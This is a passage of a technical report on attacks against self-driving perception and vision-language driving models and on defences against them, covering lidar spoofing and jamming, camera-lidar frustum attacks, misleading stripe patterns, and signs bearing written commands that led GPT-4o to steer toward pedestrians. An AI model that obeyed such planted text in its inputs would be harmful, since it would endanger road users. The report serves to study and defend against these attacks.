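Separate paths help only if an attack can't mislead both. Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues found in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) that fusion filters out crude lidar spoofing, since the camera image shows nothing where the fake points appear. They then designed the frustum attack, which keeps the data from the two sensors consistent.

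A camera box gives an object's direction but not its distance, so the object could be anywhere in a frustum, the widening pyramid of space behind the box. An attacker can choose a real car and add fake lidar points inside its frustum at a different distance. When the software projects the fake car into the image, the fake car overlaps the real one, so the camera and lidar appear to agree.

The size of the box limits this attack. Suppose the real car is 30 m away and the lidar detector draws a normal car-sized box around the fake points. At 25 m, the fake car would appear 1.2 times as wide and tall as the real one. If both boxes have the same centre, their IoU is 0.69, which passes a threshold of 0.5. At 15 m, the IoU is 0.25 and the match fails. With that threshold, the attacker could make the car appear anywhere from about 21 to 42 m away. An overestimate of 12 m could make the vehicle brake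 too late. Radar measures distance independently and could expose the error.

The team tested eight perception algorithms, including lidar-only and fused designs. Duke University's *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Vehicles* adds that the attack works on feature-level fusion and evades three specialised defences against lidar spoofing.

An attacker can also build one physical object that misleads both the camera and the lidar. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) changed the shape of ordinary objects until the neural networks for both sensors missed them. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on several types of object, and in simulation it made a car running an industry-grade driving system collide every time. The object still reflects laser pulses, so a check for any solid object in the lidar data might find it even though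 the lidar's neural network doesn't.

Khan and colleagues combine infrared light aimed at the camera with lidar spoofing in a proof-of-concept simulation. They argue that attackers can exploit the redundancy that sensor fusion is meant to provide. This attack would be harder to carry out on a road than attaching a sticker, because the attacker has to aim at two sensors on a moving car and keep the false signals aligned. A cross-check therefore makes an attack harder even where it can't prevent one.

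### What newer lidars resist

A lidar fires a laser pulse and times its return. The distance is

d = c · t / 2

where c is the speed of light and t the travel time. An echo from 40 m away takes 267 nanoseconds (ns). A simple lidar accepts any pulse of the right wavelength, so an attacker can send a false echo timed to match a chosen distance.

Newer lidars fire at slightly random moments, so an attacker cannot know when to send the false echo. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) describes this randomisation as an effective defence against injected point clouds. It works less well against jamming, in which the attacker floods the lidar with pulses. At a million pulses a second, a false pulse arrives during most listening periods, no matter when the lidar fires. The lidar usually keeps the strongest pulse, so the real echo disappears and the point cloud turns into random noise.

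Coded pulses let the lidar recognise its own light. It might send two pulses 300 ns apart for one measurement and 480 ns apart for the next, and it accepts only pairs with the expected gap. A flood attack sends so many pulses that some pairs match by chance, and an adaptive version already defeats commercial lidars that rely on this timing alone, according to Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*.

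Their own lidar chip also varies the strength of the two pulses. It accepts a pair only if

|measured gap − expected gap| ≤ τ and |measured ratio − expected ratio| ≤ ε

where τ and ε are the permitted errors. If the pulses leave with strengths of 5 and 3, and 1% of the light returns, they come back at 0.05 and 0.03. The ratio is still 5:3, however far away the object is. Two false pulses of equal strength have a ratio of 1:1, so the lidar rejects them even if the gap is right.

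In a test with a pedestrian 40 m away, jamming erased every measurement without the new check, but 73% survived with it. The result is promising but preliminary. The team scanned an indoor scene at two laser strengths and applied the strength check to the recordings afterwards, so the chip has not yet run the whole process in real time. The team also did not test an attacker who varies the strength of the false pulses or relays the lidar's own pulses. Power is unlikely to be an obstacle, because the circuit that receives and digitises the pulses uses only 3.1 mW per channel.

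#### Recovering a jammed scan

Yoshida, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation*, use the receiver's record of how the light's strength changes over time, which lidars normally discard after finding the strongest pulse. Many lidars also take several measurements at once. A jamming beam is wide enough to reach all the receivers with the same pattern, but real echoes differ because each laser beam hits a different object or part of an object. The paper's network, PULSAR-Net, removes the pulses that look like an attack and takes the strongest one left. It recovered 82% to 90% of the points when the lidar took at least four measurements at once, while subtracting the average signal recovered less than half.

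The team then jammed a production-ready lidar it had developed with a major supplier. PULSAR-Net recovered 92% of the erased vehicles in static scenes and 73% in driving scenes at speeds of up to 30.5 km/h. In static scenes, one detector's mAP fell from 0.671 to zero under jamming and rose to 0.694 after reconstruction. These tests are much stronger evidence than a simulation, but they cover seven short sequences and an attack that wasn't designed to defeat the network. An attacker with several lasers in different places might produce a less uniform pattern.

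PULSAR-Net took about 32 ms per scan on an RTX 5090, a desktop graphics card that costs too much and uses too much power for most cars. The team suggests running it only after a lighter detector has recognised jamming. The lidar also has to output its raw signal, which is about 46 million values per scan at the resolution the network uses. If the sensor discards this data, the manufacturer can't make it available with a software update.

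None of these defences stops an attack that uses a mirror, because the mirror reflects the lidar's own pulses, which carry the right code. In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) used ordinary mirrors to add false objects to a lidar scan or remove real ones. Comparing the lidar with radar is a better defence against mirrors, although a metal-backed mirror may also reflect radar.

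### Stripes, scratches and tape

A second camera is cheaper than a lidar, and two cameras side by side can measure depth. The software finds the same point in both images and measures its sideways shift, or disparity. The distance is

Z = f · B / disparity

where B is the distance between the cameras. With f = 1,000 pixels and B = 0.3 m, a point 20 m away has a disparity of 15 pixels.

Stripes make the matching ambiguous because one stripe looks like the next. *DepthVanish* (2025) writes this as C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + ns), where C measures how badly two points match, x is a pixel, d is its disparity, s is the pattern's spacing and n is any whole number. If the stripes repeat every 5 pixels, disparities of 10, 15 and 20 pixels all fit equally well, and the car could be 30, 20 or 15 m away. Repetition alone doesn't always fool the system. A small patch of repeated texture 7 m away was still estimated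 at 7.1 m, but *DepthVanish* found that regular gaps between the textures made the attack much more effective.

Sara Rampazzi's team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). The following vehicle's perception system judged part of the car to be closer than it was, by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The weakness appeared across several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. A striped fence can have the same effect, so the failure can also happen without an attacker.

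Lidar or radar would reveal the wrong distance straight away. A third camera can also help. If it forms a second pair, with its cameras 0.4 m apart, that pair's possible distances for the same stripes are about 27, 20 and 16 m, and only 20 m fits both pairs. The cheapest check needs only software, which can look for several equally good matches and mark the depth as uncertain instead of picking one. Rampazzi's team developed a defence of this kind for conventional algorithms and modified the AI models to respond differently to repeated patterns. They tested the defences in simulation and on a real vehicle.

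Damage to one lens can cause errors in the same calculation. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a scratch made a stereo camera place a surface at 2 m when it was 21 m away. The depth estimate depends on correct images from both cameras, so neither can serve as a check on the other.

*Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* (Laskov, 2026) describes a "Perspective-Shift Attack" that researchers from Munich presented at the VehicleSec conference in August 2026. The attack can shift the whole view of a camera or lidar sensor, but the attacker has to reach the car and stick a particular tape over the sensor.

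Unlike a patch on a sign, tape that bends a camera's view shifts everything seen through it. A 1° bend would make an object 30 m away appear about half a metre to one side, which could place a car in the wrong lane. The software that matches camera and lidar detections would find the same angular error across the whole taped area. It can then compare each sensor's detections with fixed objects on a map, such as poles, to tell which sensor has the tape. A camera-only car can detect the shift by comparing cameras with overlapping views. It can also check the point from which the scene seems to spread out as the car drives straight ahead, because the tape would move that point.

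Some cars correct small alignment errors automatically, which could hide evidence of an attack. A sudden 1° correction should raise an alarm, because ordinary wear and temperature changes usually act more slowly. The same check would also detect a sensor that somebody knocked out of position in a car park.

### Maps and past images

A map check takes little computation, but its reliability depends on how recent the map is. Suppose the map shows a stop sign and the camera doesn't detect one during the whole approach. If the camera misses a real sign on one approach in 500, and workers have removed one mapped sign in 1,000, the sign is about twice as likely to be still there as gone. If the map is old and 2% of its signs have been removed, the sign is about ten times as likely to be gone as still there. The software therefore needs a date for each sign, not just for the whole map.

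Roadworks cause the opposite disagreement, when the camera detects a temporary sign that the map doesn't show. A reasonable rule is that the map can make the car more cautious but can never override a sign that the sensors confirm. If the map shows a stop sign that the camera doesn't detect, the car slows down and checks again. If the camera detects an unmapped sign and lidar confirms that there is a physical plate there, the car obeys it. A convincing fake sign could still fool the car, but a human driver would probably obey it too.

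An attacker can also interfere with the car's estimate of its position on the map. *D-SLAMSpoof* injects false points to corrupt a lidar-based estimate, and *MirrorDrift* (2026) uses moving mirrors to do the same. *DisorientLiDAR* (2025) hides roadside features behind sheets that absorb infrared light, and the attack still works when the sheets are misaligned by up to 30°. The paper recommends an alarm when points suddenly disappear from important areas. Wheel and motion sensors provide another inexpensive check on the position estimate, because a car can't move 3 m sideways between two scans a tenth of a second apart.

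Past images can reveal changes that a map leaves out. A taxi could store a small numerical summary of each sign and compare it with the sign's appearance on the next trip. At 2 kB per sign, 100,000 signs need 200 MB. The comparison would detect a new sticker, but also snow, dirt or a replacement sign, so a difference should prompt a closer look rather than braking. It would miss a sticker that was there on the first trip, because the sticker would be part of the reference. The method suits taxis and commuters, who pass the same signs repeatedly, better than a car on an unfamiliar road.

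Other vehicles could report signs and hazards that a car can't see, but relying on these reports gives attackers a new way to deceive it. *Security in Collaborative Driving* describes Sybil attacks, in which one attacker pretends to be many vehicles. A digital signature can show who sent a message, but not whether the sender's sensors were right. As with maps, a car can safely use such reports to slow down, but it shouldn't ignore an object it detects just because other cars report that the road is clear.

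### The cost of a second kind of sensor

There is a serious case for using only cameras. Cameras are cheap, and a car needs them anyway to read signs and traffic lights. With one type of sensor, the maker has fewer parts to buy, align, clean and repair, and can collect data from millions of similar cars. Human drivers also rely mainly on sight. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argues that extra sensors can even reduce safety, because the car has to choose between conflicting readings. The pedestrian example shows that this choice is a real problem, and a badly chosen rule will cause needless braking.

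Removing the lidar ends the disagreement, but the camera still misses the pedestrian. Running more detectors on the camera images may not help either. In the tests by Vassilev and colleagues, all five detectors missed the same partly hidden sign. Camera systems that don't use stereo matching can also misjudge distance. *π-Jack* describes an attack on software that estimates depth from a single camera, the low-cost alternative to radar and lidar. The attack increased the average depth error by more than 14 m and caused collisions in simulation.

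The price gap has narrowed. In late 2024, the Chinese company Hesai said it would sell its ATX lidar for mass-market cars for under $200 from 2025. At $200 each, fitting one forward-facing lidar to a million cars would cost $200 million, before wiring, cleaning and the computing to process its data. Adding one lidar costs much less per car than the order-of-magnitude gap between Waymo's and Tesla's hardware might suggest, because Waymo's cars carry a whole set of sensors for driving without a human. Unlike a new sensor, better camera software can also improve cars already on the road.

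Crash records don't settle the dispute, because Waymo's taxis and privately owned Teslas differ in their roads, maps and supervision as well as their sensors. A forward radar is a sensible first addition to a low-budget Level 2 car, since it measures distance independently of the cameras and works in fog and glare, the top-ranked threats for that car. Lidar is easier to justify in a Level 4 taxi, which has no driver to notice what the cameras miss.

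## Protecting end-to-end and language-model drivers

The sensor and map checks described so far compare a list of detected objects with another source. An end-to-end model may output only a trajectory, a series of points for the car to pass through over the next few seconds. If a patch bends that trajectory to the left, AdROD and PercepGuard cannot detect the attack, because the model outputs no tracks from which a stop sign could vanish and no labels that could change from "car" to "person". A defender can still check the input images and the output trajectory.

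The largest of these models also leave little computing time for defence. Nvidia's Alpamayo models are vision-language-action models, which take in images and text and produce a written explanation and a trajectory. According to *Lost in Fog* (2026), Alpamayo R1 has 10 billion parameters, about 1,400 times as many as YOLO-small. At two bytes each, its parameters take up 20 GB.

Alpamayo first uses a vision encoder to turn camera images into a form that a language model can process. The language model then writes a short explanation, such as "slow down for the speed bumps", one word or part of a word at a time. A third network starts from random noise and refines it into a trajectory. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that this last network reads the language model's stored intermediate results, which cover the images, the car's recent motion and the explanation. *Latency Analysis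 and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) identifies the writing stage as the main bottleneck and the refining stage as the next. A defence that runs the whole model twice would therefore add a lot of delay, so defences that add little delay have to work outside the model.

Tesla's FSD uses an end-to-end model on public roads. Sun and colleagues list Waymo, Baidu's Apollo Go and the lorry company Aurora among the driverless services now operating commercially, but their list doesn't show how much of the driving any of them leaves to one network. Nvidia publishes its Alpamayo models openly, so researchers can test them without a carmaker's help.

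### Signs that give orders

A driving model that understands language may follow written instructions that appear in its surroundings. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) placed signs with short written instructions in a scene and measured how often a vision-language model changed its decision. One of their test systems was DriveLM, in which the model answers a chain of questions about images from six cameras and then chooses an action. In one scene, people are crossing in front of the car and the model brakes. When the sign is added, the model turns left towards them and outputs the explanation that this follows the traffic signal.

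The signs made OpenAI's GPT-4o choose the attacker's action in 81.8% of the DriveLM images used to design them. The team then tested the signs on new images and on a small robot car that needed to stop because another robot was blocking its way. The table shows how often each model chose the attacker's action.

| Test | Model | No sign | With sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM, new images | GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.9% |
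| DriveLM, new images | InternVL2.5 8B | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% |
| Robot car, sign beside the road | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 92.5% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | InternVL2.5 8B | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot car, sign beside the road | InternVL2.5 8B | 17.4% | 42.1% |

InternVL chose the attacker's action in a third of the new DriveLM images even without a sign, so the sign added only 18 percentage points. The robot-car rates seem to count wrong commands, not collisions, on photographs the car's camera took in various positions and lighting. In one case, GPT-4o wrote that the car might hit something if it moved, then cited the words "PROCEED ONWARD" as evidence that moving was safe.

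The team tested two general-purpose models without special training for driving, and no production car, so these results don't show that a sign can control a production car. The attacker also knew the model's instructions and could test signs on it beforehand. In a commercial car, other software might overrule the model's decision. Newer general-purpose models are still vulnerable, though. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) reports that, without a defence, instructions placed in images succeeded 47% of the time against GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and 85% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

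### Hijacking a route without a crash

An attack on an end-to-end model can succeed without causing an obvious driving error. Sun and colleagues, whose smoothing test was mentioned earlier, hijacked routes in closed-loop tests. As the victim car kept replanning towards its own destination, the lead car monitored the victim's response and changed the picture on its own rear screen.

The team used the CARLA simulator to test the attack on SimLingo, a driving model with a language component, and TCP, a much smaller network without one. A hijack counted as successful if the victim came within a few metres of the attacker's destination before time ran out. The attack succeeded against each model on 34 of 39 routes. Across both models, it succeeded in 25 of 26 runs with one junction but only 20 of 26 with three. Some failures came from simulator crashes and narrow roads, so they are weak evidence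 of the models' resistance.

On one route, the team tested the attack in 14 combinations of weather and light, and it worked fully in 11. Heavy rain blurred the screen in two of the other three, and reflected evening sun changed its colours in the third.

The hijacked cars drove smoothly. They ran no red lights, and on average they braked hard less than half as often as unattacked cars on the same routes. Their only extra violations were at two of five stop signs, where they stopped behind the lead car but didn't stop again at the line. A monitor for jerky driving would therefore have missed the attack.

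Comparing the car's position with its planned route would reveal the hijack and take almost no computation. If the navigation system calls for a left turn and the car goes straight on, satellite positioning shows the error within seconds. The system should raise an alarm after two missed turns in a row behind the same vehicle, since a single missed turn may have a harmless cause. The car can then drop back or change lanes to get the screen out of view. Sun and colleagues also call for defences that compare camera data with maps, satellite positioning and motion sensors over longer periods.

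The physical evidence is more limited. In two indoor settings, the team used a phone screen to steer a small model car whose driving model was set to go straight. In one setting, the attack changed the average steering angle from about 1° to 20° left and 13° right. In the main simulations, the attacker had the victim's model or a similar one. Patterns designed on one version of TCP also worked on two others, so a routine software update may not stop the attack.

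### Treating text as data

Ignoring all text in a scene would block commands like CHAI's, but it would also stop the car from understanding a road worker's sign, so Burbano and colleagues reject this option. They suggest filtering text in the image or commands in the model's output, and training models to resist attack signs like CHAI's.

One simple method is to extract the text from the image and pass it to the model with a note that it is untrusted data. *Repeat-After-Me* tested this kind of label and also tested halving the image resolution to blur the text. It used only images designed to fool undefended models, so the tests can't show whether the label would stop an attacker who words a sign to get around it. Lower resolution would also make distant road signs harder to read.

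In *QuISE*, Lu, Yin and Huang (2026) replace suspicious text in an image with two different irrelevant phrases and check whether the model gives the same answer to both edited images. On standard tests of misleading text, the method corrected 67.9% to 75.0% of the wrong answers and made 0.5% to 1.1% of the right ones wrong. It needs at least two runs of the model, which is too slow to do on every frame with a large driving model. It could also erase the words on a genuine "road closed" sign.

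A stricter method limits what text can make the car do. The car may slow down or stop for any readable sign, but a sign that says "proceed" can't override a detected pedestrian or a red light. Separate software has to enforce this rule, because text on a sign might cause the language model to break it. In the crosswalk scene, the rule would have kept the car still. The rule also doesn't depend on a list of forbidden words, which matters because CHAI's signs worked in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English. An attacker could still use a false sign to stop the car.

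Models differ in how readily they follow text in images. In *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026), typed attacks on GPT-4o were about five times as effective as the same kind of attack in an image, while on Qwen3-VL the two were about equally effective. A manufacturer should therefore repeat its sign tests whenever it changes the underlying language model.

#### Text that enters the model directly

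Navigation commands and transcribed speech can reach a driving model without passing through a camera. In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) corrupted Alpamayo's text input with typing errors, scrambled words and odd capital letters, without changing its meaning. In closed-loop simulations of 50 scenes, this pushed the car significantly further off course in 72% of runs with Alpamayo 1 and 48% with version 1.5. Malicious instructions in clean text had little effect on either model.

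The team's defence converts the text to lower case, removes unusual characters and corrects words against a short vocabulary. It takes almost no time, and it cut the success rate of attacks on Alpamayo 1's explanation from 84% to 43%. A manufacturer can go further by accepting only sentences that the navigation software chooses from a fixed, approved list. An attacker would then have to break into the car's computer to change the text.

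Text can also slow a model down. Teymoorianfard and colleagues found that Alpamayo's computing time rises in line with the length of its explanation, and that some corrupted inputs made the explanation much longer. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) studies text in a robot's surroundings that has the same effect. Capping the explanation's length limits the delay, but the manufacturer then has to test how the car drives when an explanation is cut off.

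### Checking the model's own explanation

Software could check a model's written explanation against its trajectory and raise an alarm if, for example, the model writes "stop for the pedestrian" but the trajectory speeds up. This works only if the two normally agree.

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) edited models' explanations and measured how far this shifted the trajectories. The table gives the average shift in metres for the same set of real driving scenes. The figures for edited text exclude the shift caused by rewording alone.

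| Model | Explanation deleted | Decision changed | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.005 | 0.64 | 3.28 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 3.24 |
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.26 | 2.58 |

Changing the stated decision moved Alpamayo-1.5's trajectory about a fifth as much as blanking the cameras did. Removing the text affected AutoVLA more than changing the text's meaning did.

The team also checked whether cars moved in the direction described in their unedited explanations. AutoVLA did so in 187 of 202 scenes in one dataset, but Alpamayo-1.5 did so in only 71 of 155, no better than chance. This may overstate the mismatch, because the team judged direction by the side on which the trajectory ended, and Alpamayo's explanations often describe small moves, such as nudging left around a parked lorry. On a right-hand bend, a car that nudges left still ends to the right of where it started.

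Other evidence suggests that the text affects speed. *VLADriveBench* (2026) found that inserting text about braking shortened Alpamayo's trajectories, while text about accelerating lengthened them. Inserted text could cause crashes when the visual evidence was weak. The effects may be smaller on real roads, because Alpamayo learned from real images and these tests used simulated ones. Alpamayo's explanation therefore affects its driving enough to be worth attacking, but is too unreliable to serve as a safety check.

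Outputs that software can compare with the trajectory are more useful. A manufacturer can train the network to output object boxes as a side task, then check whether any point of the trajectory enters a box. With 64 points and 20 objects, that takes 1,280 simple comparisons. The check is useful even if the network doesn't use the boxes to plan. But as with a fused network, one patch could corrupt both the boxes and the trajectory, so radar or a small separate detector gives a more independent list of obstacles.

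### A small detector for tampered images

*AD²* describes an attack detector that needs only the camera images and no access to the driving model. A small network reduces each image to 64 numbers. One transformer block compares the images from the left, centre and right cameras, whose views overlap, and a second compares the current images with the previous ones. The detector labels the current images as clean or as showing one of three attacks: blur caused by sound waves that disturb the image stabiliser, digitally added ghost objects, or coloured stripes from electromagnetic interference.

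In CARLA, continuous blur cut the driving score of the end-to-end model Transfuser from 100 to 0.13. Blurring one image in 11, about twice a second, still cut the score to 36.

The detector labelled all 4,450 test samples correctly, while a larger one, CyberDet, reached 98.1%. The smaller detector has 1.1 million parameters, compared with CyberDet's 23.5 million, and takes 0.16 ms per sample on a workstation graphics card. Even if a car's computer took ten times as long, the detector would use only about 3% of a 50 ms cycle.

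The perfect score comes from one simulated route and the same three attacks that the detector had learned. A method that looked for images unlike clean ones could partly separate the blur, but not the ghost objects or stripes, so the detector may miss attacks it has never seen. The test included no printed patches, misleading signs or attackers who knew about the detector. The detector raised no false alarms in 1,780 clean samples, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.17%, or about 120 an hour at 20 samples a second. Requiring several detections in a row before raising an alarm would remove many of these false alarms.

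### An independent check of the trajectory

A separate program can check each trajectory before the controller follows it. The program doesn't need to know whether a patch, a sign or fog caused a dangerous plan. A good first rule is the safe following distance from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules that researchers at the company Mobileye proposed in 2017:

d = v·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v + a·ρ)² / (2b) − u² / (2B)

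Here v is the car's speed, u is the speed of the vehicle ahead and ρ is the reaction time. The car might accelerate at up to a during that time and then brakes at b or harder. B is the hardest braking expected from the vehicle ahead. The first two terms give the distance the car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the braking distance of the vehicle ahead. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

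If both vehicles are travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the distance is 6.9 + 0.25 + 27.7 − 12.1, or about 23 m. If the trajectory would bring the car closer than that, the program can keep the path but lower the speed. For a stationary obstacle, u is zero and the distance rises to 35 m. A defence that adds 100 ms to the reaction time adds about 2 m to the 23 m distance.

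The result depends heavily on the assumed braking. If the car can always brake at 6 m/s², the required gap falls to 14 m, but that assumption is unsafe on a wet road. The program should therefore use a lower value of b in rain.

The formula takes only a few calculations per object. Most of the cost comes from measuring the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead, which a forward radar does directly. The measurements must not come from the data that the driving model uses. Mohan and colleagues used altered data to mislead path-prediction models whose average errors were below 0.08 m on clean data. A checker that read the same altered positions could approve the wrong trajectory.

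This rule alone would not have stopped the route hijack, because it requires a gap of only 11 m at 30 km/h and the attacker's car stayed about 12 m ahead. The program also needs the route comparison, a check for obstacles in the car's path, and limits on speed and sharp steering.

Strict rules can make a car too cautious. Interfuser, the other driving model in the *AD²* tests, has a built-in safety controller. Under the stronger ghost-object attack on every frame, it scored 50, compared with 5 for Transfuser. But with no attack, Interfuser completed only 74% of the route before time ran out, because it drove slowly and made unnecessary stops. The comparison is rough because the two models differ in other ways, and Interfuser sometimes scored higher under attack than without one.

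### Are reasoning models better in rare scenes?

Burbano and colleagues say the main attraction of language-based drivers is that common-sense reasoning could help in situations missing from the training data. *Lost in Fog* cites a 12% improvement in planning for Alpamayo R1 in difficult closed-loop scenarios. Even a modest gain could matter more than the new weaknesses, because cars regularly meet unusual scenes, while this report's sources describe attacks on production cars only in researchers' tests.

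However, the gain may come from what the model learned in training rather than from the explanation it writes while driving. Manalu and colleagues describe earlier work by Song and colleagues in which driving models could plan well without generating any reasoning. Deleting Alpamayo-1.5's explanation also barely changed its trajectory.

A manufacturer can test this by running the model on rare scenes with the explanation switched on and off. If the model drives equally well without the text, omitting the text saves computing time and removes one target for attackers. It would not stop the model from obeying a sign, because the images still pass through the language model. If the model drives better with the text, the manufacturer should repeat the test in rain, fog and glare before relying on the gain. *Lost in Fog* calls the effect of degraded sensors on this reasoning an open question.

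## Recognising unfamiliar conditions and responding safely

Every driving model will sometimes encounter a scene it can't handle. A runtime monitor is software that checks inputs, outputs or behaviour while the car drives, and it can raise an alarm when the model's results are no longer trustworthy. The car must then do something safer than carrying on, and recent experience with driverless taxis shows that stopping is not always safer.

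### Measuring how unfamiliar a scene is

The cheapest monitors for out-of-distribution inputs reuse numbers that the network has already calculated. Many networks first produce a raw score, or logit, for each class and then convert the logits into confidences. This conversion depends only on the differences between the logits, so it hides how large they were. The energy score keeps that information:

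E = −log Σ exp(zᵢ)

Here zᵢ is the logit for class i. Suppose a clear stop sign gets logits of 9, 2 and 1 for "stop sign", "speed limit" and "traffic light", and the red underside of an overturned trailer gets 3, −4 and −5. The network gives "stop sign" a probability of 99.9% in both cases, but the energy is −9 for the sign and −3 for the trailer. With a threshold of −5, only the trailer raises an alarm. An engineer can set the threshold by running the monitor on a million ordinary frames and choosing the energy that only ten of them exceed.

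Other monitors measure unfamiliarity in different ways:

| Method | What it measures | Extra computing | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence or energy | The network's scores for each class | Almost none | The network is confidently wrong |
| Distance in feature space | How far the network's internal description of an image lies from those of the training images | Small | The new object has familiar features |
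| Reconstruction error | How badly a network trained on ordinary data reproduces the input | A second network | The network reproduces unfamiliar inputs well too |
| Ensemble disagreement | How much several models' outputs differ | One run per model | All the models make the same mistake |

Combining detection methods can help because they catch different anomalies. *Energy-Aware NECO for Single-Pass Pixel-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) found that an energy score and a feature-space score together separated unfamiliar objects better than either did alone.

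None of these methods is very reliable even on ordinary photographs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports that common image models, with thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images, also accepted 66.5% of unfamiliar ones on average. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) points out that when an object detector misses an object, a monitor that scores its detections misses it too.

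Scoring every part of the image avoids that gap but takes more time. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (2026) reports that one such monitor, PixOOD, originally took 234.7 ms per frame on a Jetson AGX Orin. Most of the delay came from moving data between the GPU and the CPU, so the researchers moved the scoring to the GPU. An engineer should check for this kind of delay before rejecting a monitor as too slow.

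### Unusual is not the same as dangerous

Unusual images and dangerous situations do not always coincide. A lorry painted with a giant face is unusual but harmless if the car keeps its distance, whereas the image may show only a parked van when a child is about to run out from behind it.

Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, measured how well unfamiliarity predicts bad driving plans. They tested VAD, an end-to-end planner, on 5,119 recorded moments. A plan failed if it strayed more than 2 m on average from the human driver's path over three seconds, or hit a road user whom the human avoided. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the chance that a monitor rates a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen success, which is 0.5 for guessing.

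Unfamiliarity scored 0.500 when measured in the front camera's features and 0.526 when measured in the model's bird's-eye view. A small network that received only 24 numbers, describing the car's motion, the navigation command and the planned path, scored 0.900. When this network flagged the riskiest 20% of moments, the failure rate fell from 31% overall to 17% among the rest. By the same figures, about 89% of the flagged plans had failed.

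Many of these failures were probably not dangerous, because a car that drives slightly faster or slower than the human can end up 2 m away. When the team tested how well the monitor predicted plans that passed within 1 m of a vehicle or pedestrian, the score fell to 0.703. Unfamiliarity was more useful for predicting errors in a model that draws lane maps, where it scored 0.64 to 0.73. However, a monitor that used only the model's own output scored higher, at 0.825.

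Adversarial images can be dangerous, yet a monitor may not flag them as unusual. In tests on general images, *TriScore* (2026) found that energy scores separated attacked images from clean ones with an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.63. An energy monitor is therefore no substitute for a defence against patches.

A monitor can also learn what precedes a crash instead of what is ordinary. *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) trained a network to predict collisions up to three seconds ahead from the messages passed between modules of Baidu's Apollo system, such as detected objects, predicted paths and control commands. The network has about 25,000 parameters and runs in 2.49 ms on a server's CPU. In simulated drives, its AUROC was 0.77 for vehicles cutting in on a highway and 0.92 at an intersection without a protected turn, compared with 0.58 and 0.71 for a reconstruction-error monitor that used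 the same messages. The collision predictor needs examples of crashes for training, which in practice have to come from a simulator.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose a monitor raises one false alarm per 100,000 frames. At 20 frames a second, a car would have a false alarm about every 83 minutes. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day would process 720 million frames and raise 7,200 false alarms a day. If each alarm took a remote worker two minutes, the company would need 30 people working eight-hour shifts to handle them. If the fleet also had ten real emergencies a day, only about one alarm in 720 would be real.

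An engineer can reduce the number of false alarms by requiring an alarm to persist across several frames. Errors in successive frames are usually correlated, so some false alarms will persist too. If each has a 50% chance of continuing into the next frame, for example, a quarter of them will last at least three frames.

A second source cuts false alarms further. Suppose radar confirms 1% of the remaining false alarms and 90% of real emergencies. If it reports ten times a second, waiting for its next reading adds a delay of up to 100 ms.

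| Rule | False alarms a day | Real emergencies caught | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any single frame | 7,200 | 10 of 10 | None |
| Three frames in a row | 1,800 | 10 of 10 | 100 ms |
| Three frames in a row, confirmed by radar | 18 | 9 of 10 | Up to 200 ms |

At 40 km/h, the vehicle travels 2.2 m during the longest delay. The table assumes that every real emergency lasts at least three frames and that the two sources fail independently, unlike two cameras in the same fog.

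To measure the drawbacks of requiring a warning signal to persist, Cheng and colleagues compared warnings based on one frame with warnings based on three consecutive frames. They set thresholds at which about 1% or 5% of safe frames would raise an alarm.

| Scenario and false-alarm target per frame | Crashes with a warning (one frame / three frames) | Warned drives that ended in a crash (one frame / three frames) |
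|---|---|---|
| Highway, 1% | 84.0% / 64.0% | 41.2% / 45.7% |
| Highway, 5% | 100% / 100% | 37.3% / 39.1% |
| Intersection, 1% | 64.6% / 55.6% | 94.1% / 96.5% |
| Intersection, 5% | 99.0% / 91.9% | 79.0% / 83.5% |

Persistence removed few false warnings, which suggests that many of them lasted several frames. On the highway at the 1% setting, it also removed the warnings for a fifth of all crashes. Even that setting allows 12 false alarms a minute at 20 frames a second, 1,000 times the rate in the fleet example. The share of warnings that are correct would be far lower on a real road, where crashes are much rarer than in this test. Here, a third of the highway drives and three-quarters of the intersection drives ended in a crash.

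The warning times need similar caution. At the 5% setting, the median first warning on the highway came 4.2 seconds before the crash. But in the training data, only frames from the last three seconds before a crash were labelled dangerous, so more than half of these warnings came in frames labelled safe. Some may have been false alarms that happened to come before a crash.

#### Adding up weak evidence

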